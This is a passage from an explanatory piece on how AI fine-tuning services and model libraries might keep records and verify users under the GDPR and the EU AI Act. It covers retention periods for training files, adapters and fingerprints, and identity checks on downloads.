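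The conflict is greatest for training files. The hospital in the earlier example would upload discharge letters, which contain medical details that the GDPR gives extra protection. The service would find it hard to justify keeping every letter for two years in case the hospital turned out to have committed a crime. The patients aren't the service's customers and may not know that it has their data.

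Keeping different records for different lengths of time would resolve much of this. A service could keep the job's date, base model, account number and file hash for two years, since these reveal little about anyone. It could store the customer's verified name separately, as suggested earlier. It could delete ordinary training files after a few weeks but keep any that its screening had flagged or the police had asked it to preserve. The GDPR allows a company to refuse a deletion request when it needs the data for legal claims, so a customer under investigation couldn't simply have the evidence erased.

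The service might also keep the trained adapter to compare with harmful models found later. But a model can memorise parts of its training data, so an adapter trained on patients' letters may contain personal data too. A stored fingerprint of the adapter would be less likely to contain personal data, though it might be less useful for matching an altered copy.

European rules also leave some room for identity checks on downloads. The AI Act relaxes certain duties for free and open-source models, and a developer that restricts access would normally lose that benefit. The European Commission's guidelines make an exception for reasonable security measures, such as verifying users, as long as they don't unfairly discriminate, for instance by country of origin. The developer must also use the personal data only for security, not for profit. A model library could therefore ask for identification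 before someone downloads a dangerous model, but the guidelines don't require it to.
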